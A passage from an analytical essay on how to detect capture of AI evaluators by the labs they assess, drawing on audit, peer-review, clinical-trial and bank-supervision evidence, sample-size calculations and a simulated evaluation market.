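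Gujarat later adopted part of the system permanently. Since 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, and plants have paid a fixed cost.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most, though there are some hints. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy payments began. After a surprise back-check at one of their clients, auditors also seem to have become more accurate at plants outside the new system.

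An auditor who invents a reading presumably knows it is false, so the Gujarat case is better evidence about dishonesty than about cognitive capture. But a back-check exposes a wrong reading whether or not the auditor believed it.

### What AI evaluation could copy

Back-checks would be the easiest part to copy. In one respect they would work better than in Gujarat, because a plant's pollution changes from day to day, while a lab can keep the exact version of a model that the first evaluator tested. If she reported 12 failures in 200 attempts and a second team running the same test found 28, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. The second team would need the same access, and the lab should not know in advance which tests it will repeat.

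Random assignment is harder because few evaluators are qualified and they specialise in different areas. A lab with several evaluators could still draw lots for any question that at least two of them can answer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor needs time to learn a complicated client's books, and an AI lab is at least as complicated. Central payment would need something like the compulsory fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose.

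Paying evaluators for accuracy suits tests with a countable result. It would be risky for verdicts such as "robust", because these could only be checked against the second team's opinion, and evaluators would be paid for agreeing with each other. The plants also cleaned up partly because a regulator could punish them, so more truthful AI evaluations might change little if nobody can penalise a lab for what they reveal.

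### Blind re-review by outsiders

When no instrument can check an evaluator's verdict, an administrator could remove the lab's name and the evaluator's conclusion from the evidence file, then ask an outsider to write her own verdict. If embedded evaluators are consistently more lenient than outsiders who read the same files, differences in evidence cannot explain the gap.

Scientific conferences have tried something similar with reviewers. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017) describes an experiment in which some reviewers could see who had written a paper and others could not. Those who could were more likely to favour papers by famous authors and from top universities and companies. The statistical evidence was strongest for companies (p = 0.002). *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examined 5,027 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference,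 which began hiding authors' names in 2018. Scores for the most prestigious authors fell after the change. These studies concern prestige rather than friendship or money, but they show that a name can affect how experts judge the same kind of work.

Medicine offers a closer model, because in some clinical trials two assessors evaluate the same patients but only one knows who received the treatment. Hróbjartsson, in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, considers comparing their assessments more reliable than comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones, which may differ in other ways. A later review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, also expresses more confidence in comparisons made within a trial.

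Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues combined trials of this kind in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012). The assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients. But by misclassifying only about 3% of patients, those who knew which treatment each patient received exaggerated its benefit by an average of 36%, measured as an odds ratio.

A high rate of agreement is therefore poor evidence that an evaluator is unbiased, and the direction of the disagreements is much more informative. Suppose an embedded evaluator and an outsider read 200 files, each on one safeguard, and agree on 156, or 78%. If each is more lenient in 22 of the other 44 cases, neither is more lenient overall. If the embedded evaluator is more lenient in 25 and the outsider in 19, they still agree on 78%, but the embedded evaluator passes six more safeguards than the outsider, or 3% of the total.

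Reviewers should concentrate on verdicts that require judgment. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found that unblinded assessment had a negligible effect when objective and subjective outcomes were combined, but a clear effect for subjective outcomes alone. Reviewers who recheck hundreds of simple pass-or-fail results along with the few verdicts that decide whether a model is safe to release could similarly miss a bias in those few.

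A gap between the judgments of embedded evaluators and outsiders does not show which group is right. Outsiders may misread a test that an insider understands, or be biased towards alarm. Blinding can also fail, since an expert may recognise a lab from its methods. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017) used conference data to study how well reviewers could identify anonymous authors, and still strongly supported hiding their names. AI evaluations may be harder to anonymise because there are few leading labs to guess from.

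### Errors that later events expose

Later events sometimes show whether an evaluator's judgment was right. If the evaluator's mistakes nearly all favour the lab, carelessness alone is unlikely to explain them, because careless mistakes should sometimes go against the lab too.

Bank supervision provides a good test because American law makes federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually switching every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules to the same bank, and neither chooses when its turn comes. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) found that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The difference was largest for the rating of a bank's management, which leaves the most room for discretion. Banks were more likely to get into severe trouble later if their state supervisor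 had been more lenient than the federal one, so the leniency was probably a mistake in many cases rather than an equally good standard.

It was much harder to say why they were lenient, because even a large gap that predicts real failures does not show what caused it. An abstract of an earlier version by Agarwal and colleagues said that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. The 2013 version instead points to concern for the local economy and a lack of money and skilled staff. It found no support for the idea that supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks.

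State regulators also questioned the researchers' independence. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports their objection that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system, one of the federal supervisors in the comparison. Those ties do not make the findings wrong, but people who measure capture in AI oversight will face the same objection and should publish data that others can reanalyse.

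For AI evaluators, the test is biased because mistakes that favour the lab are easier to discover. If an evaluator calls a safeguard robust and attackers break it within a week, everyone can see that she was wrong. If she calls it inadequate, the lab may fix it or delay the model, and nobody will learn whether the original was good enough. Even an impartial evaluator's known mistakes will therefore mostly be too mild, so an embedded evaluator's record should be compared with those of evaluators without ties to the lab, rather than with an even split. Suppose 10 of her 12 known mistakes were too mild. If both kinds of mistake were equally likely to come to light, chance would produce a split at least that favourable to the lab only about 2% of the time. But if 80% of the known mistakes of evaluators without ties are also too mild, 10 out of 12 is unremarkable.

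### Drift and favouritism

If an evaluator's standards change gradually, her verdicts might become milder the longer she works with a lab. Short, Toffel and Hugill looked for this drift in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, using 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. They compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for the tendency of later audits to find fewer violations. Audit teams reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5, when they included someone who had audited the factory before. They reported 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid for the audit.

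Experience in the job had the opposite effect. Teams whose longest-serving member had spent more years at the auditing company reported more violations, although each extra year added less. An evaluator may therefore get better at finding faults in general while growing more lenient with one lab. If she moved to another lab, she could still use those skills.

The factory study cannot show that the returning auditors were wrong. They may have learned which apparent violations were harmless, or the managers may have learned what those auditors looked for. Nobody re-inspected the factories to check. At an AI lab, the safeguards may also improve while the evaluator is there. A fair test would have a newcomer and a long-serving evaluator judge the same safeguards in the same month.

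One way to look for favouritism is to compare how evaluators judge different labs. If evaluators embedded at Lab A judge 70% of its safeguards adequate but only 50% of Lab B's, Lab A's safeguards may simply be better. Evaluators with no tie to either lab provide a baseline. If they judge 62% of Lab A's safeguards adequate and 50% of Lab B's, their gap is 12 percentage points, compared with 20 for the embedded evaluators. The embedded evaluators therefore favour Lab A by 8 percentage points more than the baseline.

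This calculation cancels out a group's general strictness, which is useful when one group is tougher on every lab. It would also miss capture by the industry as a whole, because an evaluator who was too lenient with every lab would not favour any one of them. Better information about Lab A could produce the same 8 points, so both groups should judge the same files.

### Redactions, vocabulary and identification

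Evaluators could publish how many redactions a lab requested, how many they contested and how many the lab withdrew. An evaluator who contested 30% of requests in her first year and 5% in her third may have stopped resisting. Or the lab may have learned to ask only for reasonable redactions, or the two sides may now settle disputes over the phone before the lab makes a formal request. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider with permission to see the removed text would have to judge a sample of the redactions.

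Software can measure whether evaluators are adopting a lab's vocabulary in their reports, such as "residual failure" for a successful attack. But evaluators may adopt a term because it is precise, and a new term can spread through the whole field within months. Researchers would need to compare evaluators inside the lab with evaluators outside it who are writing at the same time. Even then, a change in vocabulary is a reason to reread the passages where the new words appear, not evidence that the verdicts are wrong.

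Researchers can survey evaluators on whether they say "we" when they talk about a lab, as Veltrop and de Haan did with Dutch financial supervisors. Evaluators can answer such questions without detecting their own bias, so these questions are more useful than asking whether they feel independent. But the answers measure an attitude rather than its effect on judgment, and someone who feels close to a lab can still report its faults accurately. Researchers could learn more by matching anonymous survey answers to verdicts on identical files, to see whether evaluators who identify more strongly with a lab also judge it more leniently.

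### How many judgments it takes

A moderate bias is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose evaluators without ties give favourable verdicts in 60% of cases, and researchers want to detect a rise to 70% among evaluators with ties. By the usual standards, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size (its power) and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of independent judgments needed in each group is approximately

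n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. The terms 0.6 × 0.4 and 0.7 × 0.3 measure how much verdicts vary by chance. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many judgments. With 60 judgments per group, the test would reliably detect a rise from 60% only if it reached about 82%.

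AI evaluators publish far too few reports for this. METR, one of the most active, published at least six reports on labs' models, monitoring or risk assessments in 2026. At six a year, it would need almost 59 years to produce the 353 needed for one group. If all 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum published at that rate, producing enough for both groups would still take nearly ten years, during which the models, evaluators and standards would change. A long report contains several verdicts, but they come from the same people and much of the same evidence, so they add less information than the same number of separate reports.

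The test needs fewer files when both groups judge the same ones, because differences between the files no longer add noise. If an embedded evaluator and an outsider disagree on 22% of files, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 170 files, each read by both. Detecting a 3-point difference, like the one in the clinical trials, would take about 1,900.

Researchers could build files from old cases or invent realistic ones, then ask many evaluators to judge each, instead of waiting for new evaluations. But one person's verdicts tend to resemble one another, because some people are stricter than others. In the simpler design, with separate files for each group, a modest correlation of 0.1 between one evaluator's verdicts would raise the requirement to about 740 judgments per group. If each person judged 12 files, the study would need 62 evaluators with ties and 62 without. METR's website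 lists only 25 technical staff, so much of the field would have to cooperate.

It might then detect a bias in the group but would not identify the captured individuals. An evaluator who gives favourable verdicts 60% of the time would approve about 7.2 of 12 files, and one with a 70% rate would approve about 8.4. Chance alone typically moves either total up or down by about 1.6, so someone who approved eight files could easily have either approval rate. Averaging over many people cancels out most of this noise but, as with the doctors' prescribing, does not show who shifted.

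A group result is still useful for setting rules. If embedded evaluators as a group judge the same evidence 10 points more mildly than outsiders do, a lab's regulator could require a second opinion on all their reports without accusing any individual evaluator.

### A simulation of evaluator capture

When real data are scarce, researchers can at least explore how capture might work in a simulated market. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* contains a small study that simulates six AI companies, an evaluator that scores their models, a regulator, a news outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds.

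In the capture scenario, the evaluator becomes a business that earns money from the companies it scores. A company can pay to submit several versions of its model and have only the best score count. Paying companies also get early information about how new tests will be scored. The paper cites a similar real case, in which Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4.

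The researchers ran the scenario 30 times with companies, funders and a regulator that followed fixed rules, and twice with language models making their decisions. In both language-model runs, capture slightly widened the gap between a model's published score and how well it satisfied customers, by 0.011 and 0.008. The companies' average spending on safety fell by about one percentage point of their budgets. The market became less concentrated in the language-model runs but more concentrated in the rule-based ones, and neither effect was statistically established.

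Two runs can suggest the direction of an effect but not its size, and the widening gap follows almost directly from the simulation's assumptions. If scores vary by chance, the best of ten attempts will average about 1.5 standard deviations above a typical one. The researchers also removed the usual delay in reporting scores, which maximized the mechanism's effect. They describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not predictions.

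The simulated evaluator has no friendships and no beliefs that could shift, so the study provides no evidence about cognitive capture. It does illustrate a bias that blind re-review would miss, because each published score could be the genuine result of a properly run test, as with selective retesting. A register of evaluations would therefore have to include unpublished attempts.

### How evaluators and labs could game the measures

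Any measure that affects an evaluator's reputation or access gives her a reason to look good on it, and gives a lab a reason to help her.

| Measure | How someone could game it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Blind re-review | Leave awkward evidence out of the file | Let reviewers request more documents |
| Errors against later events | Write verdicts too vague to be wrong | Require a probability or a clear pass or fail |
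| Drift with contact | Be lenient from the first report | Compare the first report with outsiders' verdicts too |
| Treatment of rival labs | Be equally lenient with every lab | Include judges with no ties to any lab |
| Redactions contested | Have the lab request trivial redactions, then withdraw them | Have an outsider judge a random sample |
| Vocabulary | Change the words but keep the verdict | Use vocabulary only to choose passages for re-review |
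| Identification surveys | Give the expected answers | Keep answers anonymous and report only group results |

An evaluator could also protect her reputation with showy criticism. She might publish nine severe findings about faults that the lab can fix in an afternoon, and one mild finding on whether it should release the model. Nine-tenths of her findings would be severe, but they would barely affect the lab. She may not be doing this cynically, since someone who worries about seeming too friendly may look for chances to be tough and find the easy ones first.

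The accuracy formula in Gujarat had a similar weakness. It averaged the differences between an auditor's readings and the back-checks, so a reading that was too high for one pollutant could offset one that was too low for another. Such an average detects consistent bias well, but someone who is lenient on the important judgments can still score well by being harsh on unimportant ones. An oversight body could avoid the problem by deciding in advance which verdicts would hurt the lab most and scoring those separately.

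Rewarding harshness would create the opposite bias. If evaluators were considered more independent the more faults they reported, they would have a reason to exaggerate, and labs would have a good excuse to ignore them. The measures should therefore count unjustified alarms as errors too, even though these are harder to find. One way to find them is to include some files in which the safeguards are known to work, alongside the files that contain a hidden fault.

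Evaluators also find it harder to prepare for a check if they do not know which judgments it will cover. In Gujarat, auditors knew that the colleges would repeat one reading in five, but not which ones, so they could not be careful with only those readings. An AI oversight body could likewise announce how often it will re-review verdicts, then choose the cases at random after the evaluator has submitted her report.
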